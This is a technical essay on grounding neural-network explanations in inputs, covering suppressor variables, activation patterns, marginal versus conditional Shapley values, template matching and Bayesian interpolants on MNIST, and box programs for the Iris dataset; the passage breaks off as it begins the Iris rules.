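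The size of a pixel's weight doesn't show how much signal the pixel carries. If the lighting affects the margin only half as much, so that x₂ = d/2, the unit needs weights of (1, −2) to cancel the lighting. The pixel with no signal then has a weight twice as large in magnitude as the pixel with all of it. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) conclude that this kind of structured noise largely determines the direction of the weights in a linear model.

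An input unrelated to the class can get a large weight even if it doesn't cancel the noise perfectly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a two-class problem in which only x₁ depends on the class but the noise in the two inputs is correlated. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, their formula for the best possible classifier gives weights of about 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂. They also showed that x₂ counts as important under two common tests, removing an input and randomly shuffling its values across examples. The classifier does need x₂, but Wilming and colleagues object to this result because they count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the class.

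### Activation patterns

The covariance calculation above is the core of a method that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for brain imaging. They distinguish a model's weights, which show how to extract a signal from the inputs, from its activation pattern, which shows how the inputs vary with that signal. For a model with a single output y = Σwᵢxᵢ, the pattern is

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, y) / Var(y).

This is the average change in input i when the output rises by one, according to the best linear fit. In the scanner example the pattern is (1, 0).

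If all pixels have the same variance and are uncorrelated, the pattern is a rescaled copy of the weights. Correlation can make the two differ, but doesn't always. In the earlier toy dataset, where left, right, top and bottom strokes are equally common, opposite corners are perfectly negatively correlated, yet the pattern is still proportional to the weights, at 0.25 on the left and −0.25 on the right.

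A natural equivalent for a hidden predicate is the average image over inputs where the predicate is true, minus the average image over inputs where it is false. At each pixel, this difference is proportional to the covariance between the pixel's value and the truth of the predicate. In the scanner example, the difference is zero at x₂ for any threshold.

Kindermans and colleagues tested whether weights resemble patterns in VGG-16, a large image classifier. For each unit, they used a candidate direction to estimate the signal in the input, subtracted the estimate, and measured how well the remainder predicted the unit's output. The better the direction, the less the remainder should predict. In the first layer, the weights did better than random directions, which suggests that they resembled the patterns there. In higher layers, they did little better than random directions, while directions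 learned from data did much better. The digit predicates in NeuroLogic are also in the first layer, but VGG-16's first-layer filters cover only 3 by 3 pixels, so the result may not carry over to units that take a whole image as input.

A single pattern also isn't enough for a non-linear model, because different features can matter for different inputs. PatternLocal, a method from Gjølbye and colleagues, therefore computes a separate pattern for each input. It starts from an explainer such as LIME, which switches parts of the input on and off and fits a linear formula to the model's responses. It then calculates how each feature covaries with the formula's output across the training examples, giving more weight to those near the input being explained.

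Their toy example has three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the task is to tell whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the best linear approximation has weights (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ seems as important as x₁. Multiplying these weights by the covariances of the inputs gives (1, 2, 0), which removes x₃.

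However, this calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which change when we consider only nearby examples. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d are Gaussian with variance 1, and the influence of an example falls off with distance as a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The result is then proportional to about (0.58, 0.92, 0.17). The suppressor is much less important but has not disappeared. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the pattern approaches the original weights.

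The experimental results are mixed as well. On artificial images of block shapes hidden in noise, PatternLocal clearly beat other explainers on most non-linear tasks. When the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was spatially correlated, simple edge detectors did as well or better. Another test, on brain scans with artificial lesions, measured how far an explainer's importance scores would have to move to coincide with the lesions, where 0 is perfect. PatternLocal scored 0.166, LIME 0.171 and Integrated Gradients, an older method, 0.101. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal scored best at 0.102, compared with 0.158 for the next best method and 0.196 for LIME. Even then, 83% of its importance fell outside the lesions on average, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied far more from scan to scan.

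These numbers don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing XAI methods" on both benchmarks. PatternLocal's settings, like those of the other adjustable explainers, came from a search that used the true locations, which nobody knows for a real network. The method does seem well suited to MNIST in one respect, because it works best when images are aligned with one another, as centred digits are.

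### Border pixels and leftover weights

Some weights in a digit network have nothing to do with either signal or noise. Because MNIST digits are centred, some pixels at the edge of the image are blank in every training example. Let z = Σwᵢxᵢ + b be a unit's weighted sum. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in wᵢ on the network's loss is

∂loss/∂wᵢ = (∂loss/∂z) × xᵢ.

If xᵢ is 0 in every example, this gradient is always 0. Training adjusts weights in proportion to the gradient or to running averages of it, so wᵢ keeps its random starting value.

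Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, including those on blank inputs. *The staircase property* (2021) includes a formal proof for a related training procedure, in which a penalty on the weights brings those on blank inputs to zero. In ordinary training, the shrinkage can be slow. AdamW, a common training method, reduces such a weight by only 2% over 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay rate of 0.01.

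The argument also requires blank pixels to have the value 0. Many people first subtract the dataset's average brightness and divide by the standard deviation, which turns a blank pixel into about −0.42. The weights of always-blank pixels then receive updates, but they all receive the same update because the pixels have the same value. Without weight decay, the random differences between these weights therefore remain.

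These leftover weights can also affect a proof. Suppose 60 border pixels have random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. The worst-value check assumes full ink at every free pixel with a negative weight, which lowers the sum by about 0.48 on average. A set of pixels can fail the check for this reason alone, although no training image has ink at the border. The activation pattern is zero at these pixels because their values are constant and so can't covary with anything.

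*Sign Lock-In* (2026) found that most weights keep the sign of their random starting value, including in an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units. A weight's sign still shows which way its pixel moves the weighted sum, but a small weight's sign may be weak evidence of what the network has learned. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015) describes networks with 256 hidden units that learned to reproduce MNIST digits. Their trained weights looked like noise when training began from a standard choice of weights, but showed faint outlines of digits when the starting weights were much smaller. The starting weights can therefore affect whether someone sees a template in the trained ones.

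### What a function computes and what it tracks

In the scanner example, "the unit subtracts x₂ from x₁" and "the unit tracks the ink, which affects only x₁" are both true. Researchers disagree about which kind of statement an explanation should contain. Much of the debate concerns Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs by revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and crediting each with the average change it makes to the expected output.

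The result depends on what one assumes about the inputs still hidden. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values draw them from the dataset without regard to the inputs already revealed. Conditional (or observational) values draw them from cases that match the revealed inputs. For the model x₁ − x₂ with Gaussian s and d, this gives:

| Case | Input | Marginal credit | Conditional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
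| s = 1, d = 1 | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| s = 1, d = 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) |

In the first case, only the conditional values give the suppressor no credit. In the second, they give it a quarter of the total, because learning that the lighting is average makes it more likely that the brightness of x₁ comes from ink. So conditional values reflect the correlations in the data, but they don't remove suppressors the way an activation pattern does.

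Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the application. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Marginal values gave body mass index no credit, since the model didn't use it. Conditional values did give it credit, because it correlates with inputs that the model used. Crediting an unused input is a mistake if the goal is to explain what the model computes, but it could help reveal that a lender's model excludes a protected characteristic but relies on close substitutes for it.

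The best argument for being true to the model is that an explanation of a model should depend on that model. An explanation of how a bank's formula treats applicants should not change because a column the formula ignores correlates with one it uses. Chen and colleagues tested this on loan data by setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But the test heavily favours that ranking, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change produced by setting it to its average. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective.

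The strongest argument for conditional values is that marginal values rely on inputs that never occur. Mixing pixels from different digits produces images unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output on them may be arbitrary. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, argues that such outputs have little practical relevance and that marginal values mislead when features are highly dependent. Conditional values can also be better for learning about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes than marginal values did because they shared credit within each group. Marginal values did about as well with a model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took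 seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third answer, which depends on why the inputs are correlated. In its linear example, the causal values equal the marginal ones if two inputs have a common cause, and the conditional ones if they influence each other. Pixels covary because the same pen stroke or lighting affects them, not because they influence each other, so this argument supports the marginal view for images. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

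The two kinds of statement are not interchangeable for grounding. Suppose a hidden predicate is true exactly when x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, meaning there is at least an average amount of ink. The activation pattern (1, 0) correctly shows that only x₁ has any signal, which suggests the simpler condition x₁ ≥ 0. With Gaussian s and d, that condition agrees with the predicate only 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A grounding with perfect fidelity has to include x₂, even though x₂ alone carries no information about the ink.

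## Two ways to turn digit predicates into pixel conditions

On MNIST, the exact condition for a first-layer predicate is an inequality with 784 weights, and the priors about ink and correlation are meant to help shorten it enough to read. Geng and colleagues tried to shorten it by reducing a unit's weights to a template and counting how many pixels match. Five years earlier, in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, McMillan (2020) searched thousands of images for a handful of pixels whose brightness predicts what a digit network will do.

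### Template matching in NeuroLogic

Geng and colleagues explained mnistfc_256x4, a network from a collection of benchmarks for software that proves properties of neural networks. They built rules from predicates on its first hidden layer, then replaced each predicate with a condition on the pixels.

Besides the priors about ink and correlation, they state a third, which concerns a 28-by-28 "convolution". A convolution slides a small filter across an image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels at each position. A 3-by-3 filter fits into an MNIST image in 26 × 26 = 676 positions. A 28-by-28 filter fits in only one, and there the calculation gives

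w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄.

This is the ordinary dot product of weights and pixels that every first-layer unit computes. Calling it a convolution adds no assumption about digits and doesn't let one filter find the same shape anywhere in the image, which is the usual advantage of convolutions.

Geng and colleagues ground a predicate in pixels by turning each pixel and each of the unit's weights into "high" or "low", then counting the positions where the two match. They treat the predicate as true if the count reaches a threshold.

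This calculation does not depend on the correlation prior, because shuffling the pixels and the weights in the same way leaves every count unchanged. The prior may be a reason to expect the template to look like a pen stroke, but the rule gives the same answers whether or not the template looks like one. The ink prior does help, because it lets a reader interpret a "high" pixel as ink.

### What counts as a match

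One example is a unit with a 3-by-3 input and weights of +1 in the middle column and −1 in the other two. Its predicate is that the weighted sum is at least 2. We could count a match only where a pixel with ink falls on a high weight, or also where a blank pixel falls on a low weight. The table gives both counts for six images.

| Image | Weighted sum | Predicate | Ink on high weights | All matches |
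|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin stroke in the middle column | 3 | True | 3 | 9 |
| The same stroke with one pixel missing | 2 | True | 2 | 8 |
| The full stroke plus one pixel at the side | 2 | True | 3 | 8 |
| The full stroke plus the whole left column | 0 | False | 3 | 6 |
| Filled square | −3 | False | 3 | 3 |
| Blank image | 0 | False | 0 | 6 |

If we count only inked pixels, the thin stroke and the filled square both match all three high weights, even though their sums are 3 and −3, so no threshold on the count can separate them. A completely inked image gets the highest possible count for every template, so it would satisfy the grounded version of every predicate that any image can satisfy. Counting this way assumes that added ink never makes a predicate false, which is wrong for any unit whose negative weights matter.

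MNIST contains no filled squares, but the same error can affect real digits. A unit might separate 3s from 8s using negative weights in the gaps on the left side of the 3. A count of inked matches doesn't include those weights, so an 8 that covers the 3 would also pass. The rules also contain negated predicates, which could exclude some of these 8s. That would improve the rules' accuracy without making the template a better description of the unit.

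In the toy example, the problem disappears if blank pixels on low weights also count as matches. As long as every pixel is either fully inked or blank, the number of matches then equals the weighted sum plus 6, the number of negative weights. The predicate is therefore equivalent to the M-of-N condition "at least 8 of the 9 positions match". Counting these blank pixels gives an equivalent condition for any unit whose weights are all +1 or −1, whereas leaving them out can make the grounding fail completely.

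When blank pixels count as matches, a large share of matches is weak evidence by itself. A blank image matches 6 of 9 positions, and about four-fifths of all MNIST pixels are blank. Leftover weights at the border do no harm here, because pixels that are blank in every image add the same number of matches to each one, and the threshold can allow for that.

However, real weights differ in size, and binarising them discards the sizes. In a modified version of the toy unit, the centre pixel has a weight of 2.5, the pixels above and below it have 0.1, and the other six have −0.1. An image with ink only at the centre has a sum of 2.5 and 7 matches. An image with ink only above and below the centre has a sum of 0.2 and 8 matches. The predicate is true of the first image but false of the second, which has more matches, so no threshold on the count can reproduce it. Binarising the pixels can cause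 a separate error when an image contains grey pixels.

To estimate how much the sizes of the weights matter in a typical case, suppose that a unit's weights follow a bell curve around zero and that the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Replacing each weight with its sign gives a sum whose correlation with the original is √(2/π), or about 0.80. If both sums are roughly bell-shaped, a predicate that is true of half the images agrees with its simplified version on about 79% of all images. Correlations between pixels could raise or lower this agreement.

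A template may also not resemble anything, even in an accurate classifier. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares two digit classifiers that have no hidden units and compute one weighted sum per digit. One was trained with cross-entropy, the standard objective, and reached 92.50% test accuracy. The other was trained with an objective that draws each digit's weights towards the average image of that digit, and it reached 92.49%. The second classifier's weights look like digits and are almost zero at the border, while the first classifier's weights lack this clear form. Hidden units may behave differently, but there is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce clear pictures in them.

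### What the accuracy figures can show

Geng and colleagues report accuracy at three stages:

| Stage | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 99.09% | 97.64% |
| Rules over hidden predicates | 91.32% | 89.38% |
| Rules after grounding in pixels | 83.44%, split not stated | 83.44%, split not stated |

Replacing the network with rules over yes-or-no statements, before grounding, caused the larger loss on test images, 8.26 percentage points. Grounding caused a further loss of 5.94 points if the last figure is for test images, or 7.88 if it is for training images. Elsewhere, the paper gives 97.52% without reconciling it with the 83.44%.

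Because the network makes so few mistakes, we can use the grounded rules' accuracy to estimate their fidelity, meaning how often they agree with the network. If 83.44% is test accuracy, the rules are wrong on 16.56% of the images and the network on 2.36%. If the rules give the same wrong answer wherever the network is wrong, the two disagree on 14.2% of the images. If they are never wrong on the same image, they disagree on 18.92%. Overall fidelity is therefore between about 81% and 86%. The training figures would put it between about 82% and 84%.

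The grounded rules agree with the network of Geng and colleagues hardly more often than a method that doesn't use the network at all. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that comparing each MNIST test image with the average image of every digit classifies 82.0% of the test images correctly. By the same arithmetic, this method would agree with the network on between 80% and 84% of the test images. The agreement of the grounded rules therefore can't by itself show that the templates describe the hidden units.

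Knowledge of digit shapes can help even without data. In the same study, researchers asked Astra, a language model, to write the weights of a small digit network without seeing any images. It designed detectors for strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and matched their outputs against several imagined variants of each digit. The resulting networks scored much better than chance but below 82.0%.

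Geng and colleagues do not report the fidelity of each grounded predicate, and it can't be inferred from the accuracy of the complete rules. If a rule used 15 predicates, as their ResNet50 rules do, and each template were right on 98% of images, with independent errors, all 15 would be right on only 74% of images. But a wrong value for one predicate often turns a pattern into another on the same digit's list, which leaves the answer unchanged. The complete rules could therefore be poor with good templates or fairly good with poor ones.

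### How Bayesian interpolants work

McMillan's method adapts the Craig interpolant, an idea from automated reasoning. If a statement A implies a statement B, an interpolant is a statement I such that A implies I, I implies B, and I uses only terms that A and B share. It can serve as an explanation because it leaves out the terms in A that do not appear in B. McMillan weakens "implies" to "makes highly probable" and lets the explainer choose the terms. For a digit, A is "the input is this particular image" and B is "the network outputs 7". The explanation I is a condition on some hidden units or, in a further step, on some pixels.

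Two measures describe such a condition:

- **Precision** is the share of images that meet the condition for which the network gives the predicted answer.
- **Recall** is the share of images with that answer that meet the condition.

If a condition holds for 20 of the 4,000 images that a network labels as 7, and for no other images, the condition's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.005. Both measures use the network's answers, not the true labels. Precision therefore measures fidelity to the network, but only on the images where the condition holds.

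The network in the experiment is convolutional and has a test accuracy of 98.2%. It slides 28 filters of 3 by 3 pixels over the image, and a pooling layer then keeps the largest output in each 2-by-2 block. This leaves 4,732 units, which feed a layer of 128 ReLU units and then ten outputs. To explain why the network labels an image as 7, McMillan first looks for a condition on the pooling units, using 20,000 training images:

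1. For each unit, find the highest lower bound that holds for the image itself and for at least 55% of the images that the network labels 7. Find the lowest upper bound in the same way.
2. From all these bounds, choose the one with the highest precision.
3. If precision is still below 98%, keep only the images that meet the bound, multiply the 55% by 0.9, and search again.
4. Join the chosen bounds with "and". Stop when precision reaches 98% or the condition reaches a maximum length.

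Suppose that one unit has the values 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on five images labelled 7. The highest lower bound that at least 55% of these images meet is 5, which holds for three of the five. To explain the image with the value 4, we have to lower the bound to 4, because an explanation must be true of the image it explains. The search favors tight bounds because they usually have higher precision, though this is not guaranteed.

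McMillan also gives a small example of how adding a bound affects precision and recall. The first bound holds for seven points, including five of the six class members, so its precision is 5/7 and its recall is 5/6. Adding a second bound, on another variable, excludes both points outside the class but also one class member, which raises precision to 1 and lowers recall to 4/6.

For the first ten images that the network labelled 7, the search needed 3.2 bounds on average, and the resulting conditions had a precision of 0.982 and a recall of 0.123. Recall is low largely because of the settings, which only require the first three rounds to keep at least 55%, 49.5% and 44.55% of the remaining 7s, or about 12% overall. When McMillan raised the minimum, precision on new images rose slightly, because a condition that fits very few training images is more likely to fit them by accident.

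### From units to twelve pixels

A bound on a pooling unit is as unreadable as any other hidden predicate, so McMillan runs the search again for each bound to explain, using only pixels, why the unit meets it. The condition for the whole image is the conjunction of the resulting pixel bounds.

The search considers only pixels that can affect the unit through the network's connections. A pooling unit depends on four overlapping 3-by-3 patches, which together cover a 4-by-4 patch of the image, its receptive field. The search therefore has 16 pixels to choose from instead of 784, and 32 possible bounds per round instead of 1,568. McMillan introduces this limit to reduce accidental fits. It also prevents an explanation of a unit in the top right corner from using a pixel at the bottom left that merely tends to have ink at the same time.

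The resulting conditions are short, using an average of 12.4 of the 784 pixels in the thirty examples McMillan displays (ten each of the digits 7, 5 and 3). To measure how well such conditions predict the network's answers, McMillan computed them for 1,000 images, 100 for each digit, and applied them to 40,000 other images. The network had trained on those 40,000 images, but the search had not used them. Precision averaged 0.996 and recall 0.005.

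This precision was higher than McMillan expected. If three pixel conditions each predict a bound with 98% precision, and the three bounds together predict the answer with 98% precision, the precision of the whole chain should be roughly 0.98⁴, or 0.92. McMillan suggests that the pixel conditions imply stronger activations than the bounds require, because pixels vary together. If so, a lower target precision could give simpler conditions.

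The average precision of 0.996 also covers only 49% of the 1,000 conditions, presumably the broader ones. The other 51% held for none of the 40,000 images, so they have no measured precision. Even for the conditions it covers, the average is better evidence about the group than about any one explanation. With roughly 4,000 images per digit, a recall of 0.005 corresponds to about 20 images. If a condition holds for only five images and the network gives the predicted answer for all five, a standard 95% confidence bound still allows a true precision as low as 55%.

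Rules over hidden units can be broader than this. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a replication study, gives one rule per digit for an MNIST network, along with rules for other features such as circles. The rules averaged 99.63% precision, 60.30% recall and 23.4 terms. Some seem to use the output scores, which would make the task easy. But the rules for 0, 6, 7 and 9 appear to use first-layer units, and their recall was between 53% and 86%. McMillan's conditions are narrower partly because each explains a single image with few terms. Translating them into pixel conditions narrows them much further, probably because handwriting varies. A stroke shifted by a pixel or two can miss a position where the condition requires ink, while a pooling unit can tolerate small shifts.

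### Pixels that have to be blank

Many of McMillan's pixel conditions are upper bounds, which require a pixel to be blank (dark in the usual white-on-black display). For most of the 7s, the condition requires ink at the upper right corner, where the two strokes meet, and no ink above and to the left of the strokes. The most prominent feature is the top horizontal stroke for the 5s and the three horizontal segments for the 3s. McMillan invites readers to try drawing another digit that passes through all the bright points without touching the dark ones.

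A pixel condition can require some pixels to be blank, which a count of inked matches ignores. In the 3-by-3 example, "the middle column has full ink and the other pixels are blank" is true of the thin stroke and false of the filled square. Correlation between pixels helps keep McMillan's conditions short, but nobody has to state it as a prior because the search finds it in the images.

Several popular methods can't show the role of blank pixels. Integrated Gradients, for instance, gives each pixel a score proportional to its difference from a baseline image. If the baseline is entirely blank, every blank pixel scores zero, even if the network depends heavily on that pixel being blank. On ten 7s, McMillan found that Integrated Gradients and a similar method, DeepLift, marked almost every inked pixel as relevant. A contrastive method that looks for important blank pixels isolated a small region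 for some of the 7s, but a 2 or a 4 could still fit most of those explanations. The comparison only involved looking at ten images of one digit, so it illustrates the differences between the methods but doesn't measure them.

### Prediction without causation

McMillan calls a Bayesian interpolant "a statistical explanation, not a causal explanation". Its pixels might be correlated with the output without contributing to it. Receptive fields reduce this risk but do not remove it. If two pixels in the same 4-by-4 patch always have the same value, the search may select the one that the unit does not use.

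The same doubt applies to the hidden units. Three or four of the 4,732 units can predict the answer, which suggests to McMillan that the network's representation is highly redundant, so other units might have predicted it equally well. A high-precision condition shows that its units are sufficient to predict the answer on these data, but the network might give the same answer without them.

McMillan argues that this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer. If a short condition on sensible features almost always goes with the answer 7, it supports the answer even if the network reached it in another way. It matters a great deal for grounding, because grounding aims to find out what a particular unit responds to.

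### What each method gains and loses

The figures of 83.44% and 0.996 can't be used to rank the methods, because the first is accuracy over a whole set of images, including the difficult ones, while the second is agreement with the network on the few images that meet a condition. With a recall of 0.005, covering all the images of one digit would take at least 200 conditions, even if none overlapped.

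A template covers every image, and because it comes from the unit's own weights, it changes if further training reverses the sign of a large weight. However, it discards weight sizes and grey values, and it is long. A person can take in a template with 784 positions at a glance when it is shown as a picture, but written as an M-of-N condition, it would be no more readable than the original inequality.

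McMillan's conditions are short enough to check by eye, and their precision has been measured. But each condition describes only one image, and searching a different collection of handwriting could select different pixels for the same image and network.

The two methods also suit different networks. In mnistfc_256x4, every first-layer unit has a weight for every pixel, so limiting the search to a unit's receptive field excludes nothing. One could instead limit the search to pixels with large weights, but those may be suppressors that carry no signal themselves. Templates reveal little about McMillan's network, because a filter's nine weights don't show where in the image the filter matters or whether the explanation needs its output to be high or low. McMillan found filters that looked like edge or line detectors but served as evidence in blank regions. Someone who read such a filter as a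 template would expect a line where the explanation requires no ink.

Both approaches rely on digits being centred and similar in size, an assumption that Geng and colleagues do not list among their priors. Moving a 7 three pixels to the left changes most of its matches with a template and would probably violate a condition on twelve fixed pixels. MNIST's creators centred the digits in advance, but digits in photographs of street signs do not come centred.

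### Later work on digits

In the later version of NeuroLogic, Geng and colleagues leave out the digit experiment and treat grounding as a learning problem. They collect inputs for which a predicate is true and inputs for which it is false, then search for a short formula that separates the two sets. They use this method for tables of measurements, and describe general grounding strategies as a challenge for the research community.

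In the closest successor on MNIST, *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU units. For each hidden unit, they took the difference between the average of the training images that switch it on and the average of those that leave it off. The resulting map is the activation pattern of a hidden predicate, up to a different scale at each unit, so it excludes suppressors not associated with the unit's state. This method also works at any depth, whereas a template of input weights exists only in the first layer.

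A map can't yet serve as a condition because it has no threshold for deciding whether a new image should switch the unit on, and Yerrapati and colleagues give no score for how well the maps predict this. Averages can also mislead when a unit responds to more than one shape. If a unit is on for both 1s and 0s, its average image is a ring with a bar through it, which resembles neither digit. A low activation threshold makes such mixtures more likely, and Yerrapati and colleagues count a unit as on whenever its activation is above zero. NeuroLogic instead sets each threshold to separate one class from the rest.

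Yerrapati and colleagues also record which patterns of active units each digit produces, much as NeuroLogic does, and present a theorem that these patterns determine the class. The proof assumes that images of different classes never share a pattern. This is true in their small example with two yes-or-no inputs, where the pattern includes the inputs. For MNIST they leave the pixels out of the pattern, so two images could activate the same hidden units to different degrees and get different labels. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the digit patterns are reliable rules.

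Pixels can matter jointly, which single-pixel scores don't capture. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) addresses this with a search for important sets of pixels in binary digit images. For separating 0s from 8s, the most important pixels were those of the bar inside the 8. This is a plausible answer about the classifier, but it doesn't give the combination of ink and blank space that makes a particular hidden predicate true.

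In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) apply Craig interpolation in its original, strict form to digit networks. They compute conditions that provably guarantee the network's answer for every input that meets them, including inputs unlike any digit. The conditions can relate pixels to one another instead of bounding each separately. Because the conditions can take up megabytes, the researchers present them as pictures that show how far one can darken the pixels of a digit without losing the guarantee.

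## Boxes and trees for tabular measurements

Tables are usually easier to ground than images because a row has fewer inputs and each input has a name. An iris flower has four measurements in centimetres, so a first-layer predicate is an inequality with four weights instead of 784. In the first version of NeuroLogic, Geng and colleagues give three ways to express such predicates: keep the inequality, describe the class's region by a shape one already expects the data to have, or assume that the class fits in boxes.

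Keeping the inequality requires no prior and loses nothing, but as with pixels, one measurement can make up for another. The condition "0.5 × petal length + petal width ≥ 3" holds for a petal 4 cm long and 1 cm wide, and also for one 2 cm long and 2 cm wide. A rule that joins three predicates requires three such sums.

The usual example of a known shape is the ellipse. If a class's measurements follow a bell curve in every direction (a Gaussian distribution), most of the class lies in an ellipse around its average. The ellipse can tilt to reflect that longer petals tend to be wider. But it only describes where the flowers are, so we still have to check that the predicate is true there. With two measurements, the ellipse that holds 95% of the class extends √5.99 standard deviations from the average in any direction. If the average flower has a weighted sum of 5, and the sum has a variance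 of 0.25 across the class, the lowest sum in the ellipse is 5 − √(5.99 × 0.25), or about 3.78. The predicate holds throughout the ellipse if the threshold is at most 3.78.

A box bounds each measurement separately, so it can't tilt the way an ellipse can. For four measurements, a box takes eight numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each, whereas an ellipse takes fourteen (four averages and ten variances and covariances).

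### The box program

To find a box, Geng and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are linear and some of the variables must be whole numbers. In its basic form, such a program has a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ for each feature i, and a variable zₙ for each training example n of the class. The variable zₙ is 1 if the box covers the example and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises

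Σzₙ − λ × Σ(uᵢ − lᵢ),

which is the number of covered examples minus a penalty on the size of the box. With λ = 2, for instance, widening the box by one unit is worthwhile only if this covers more than two further examples. Without a penalty, the solver would have no reason to prefer a tight box to one that stretches far beyond the data.

One group of constraints connects zₙ to the box. For the lower bounds, it is

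xₙᵢ ≥ lᵢ − M × (1 − zₙ),

where xₙᵢ is the value of feature i in example n and M is a very large number. If zₙ is 1, the term with M vanishes and the example has to lie above the bound. If zₙ is 0, the constraint is so loose that it has no effect. The upper bounds work the same way. A class that needs several boxes has one such variable for every pair of example and box.

The other constraints connect the box to the network by requiring the rule's predicates to be true at the corners. A weighted sum is lowest at some corner of a box, so if a first-layer predicate is true at every corner, it is true everywhere inside. But a box with d features has 2ᵈ corners, which is 16 for four features, 1,024 for ten, and about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand. Geng and colleagues therefore relax the program and check only a sample of the corners.

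Geng and colleagues also print the corner constraint with its inequality reversed. Their predicate is Wx + b ≥ t, where W is the weights, b the bias and t the threshold. Subtracting the bias from both sides gives Wx ≥ t − b, but the printed constraint is Wx ≤ T − b, where T is also the threshold. For a unit that passes on one measurement, with a threshold of 0.5, the predicate is x ≥ 0.5 and the printed constraint is x ≤ 0.5. A solver using the printed constraint would return boxes in which the predicate is false or only just true. The printed direction would suit a negated predicate, but the rules they turn into boxes contain none. This may be a misprint, since their boxes fit the data well, but anyone who reimplements the method has to reverse the inequality.

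### Why one corner is enough

Sampling corners is unnecessary, because the worst-value check for pixels also works for a box. The worst value of a feature is its lower bound if its weight is positive and its upper bound if the weight is negative. The predicate therefore holds throughout the box exactly when

(sum of wᵢlᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over negative weights) + b ≥ t.

The solver now chooses the bounds, but the weights are fixed, so the condition is linear in the bounds and can be added directly to the program. It replaces 2ᵈ constraints per predicate with one, and it is exact. For a negated predicate, the sum must stay below the threshold at the opposite corner, where it is highest.

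Take the predicate 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 and two boxes. In both, x₁ runs from 1 to 2. In the small box x₂ runs from 0 to 1, and in the large one from 0 to 2.

| Corner | Small box | Large box |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ low, x₂ low | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ high, x₂ low | 4 | 4 |
| x₁ high, x₂ high | 3 | 2 |
| x₁ low, x₂ high | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum is lowest at the corner that combines the lower bound of x₁, whose weight is positive, with the upper bound of x₂, whose weight is negative. In the small box, the sum at this corner is 1, so the predicate holds throughout the box. In the large box, the sum there is 0, so the predicate fails. Someone who checked only the other three corners, where the sums are all at least 2, would wrongly accept the large box. The predicate is false in a triangle that covers an eighth of that box.

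With more features, a sample of corners is less likely to include the worst one. A ten-feature box has 1,024 corners, so a random sample of 100 includes the worst one less than 10% of the time. A box that violates the predicate badly will often fail at many corners, so sampling can catch large mistakes but miss small ones.

The exact check is standard geometry. An exercise in UT Austin's *Problem Set 8* is to write a linear program for the axis-aligned rectangle with the largest perimeter inside a polygon. The worst-corner constraint solves it. In *Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets*, Behroozi (2019) mentions an earlier model by Amenta for boxes inside more general convex regions, which has exponentially many constraints. A linear inequality has the same worst corner wherever the box lies, but with a curved boundary the worst corner can change as the box moves.

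Even with the exact check, boxes fit slanted boundaries poorly. If x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the predicate x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 is true in a triangle, and the largest box inside that triangle covers half of it. With n boxes arranged like a staircase, the uncovered share is 1/(n + 1), so nine boxes still miss a tenth. A single box does much worse in higher dimensions, covering 9.4% of the corresponding corner of a four-dimensional cube and 0.04% in ten dimensions. The method can still work because real examples don't fill the space evenly. A box that covers a tiny share of the region can contain nearly every example of a class, and using the box prior means assuming that it will.

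### The Iris network

Geng and colleagues try the box program on Iris, a classic dataset of 150 flowers, 50 from each of the species Setosa, Versicolor and Virginica. The measurements are the length and width of the sepals and petals. The network has two hidden layers of 12 units. It was trained on 120 flowers and tested on the other 30.

After merging, the rules over hidden predicates are short:

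- P₃ ∧ P₁₀ ∧ P₁₁ ⇒ Setosa
- P₅ ∧ P₆ ∧ P₉ ⇒ Virginica
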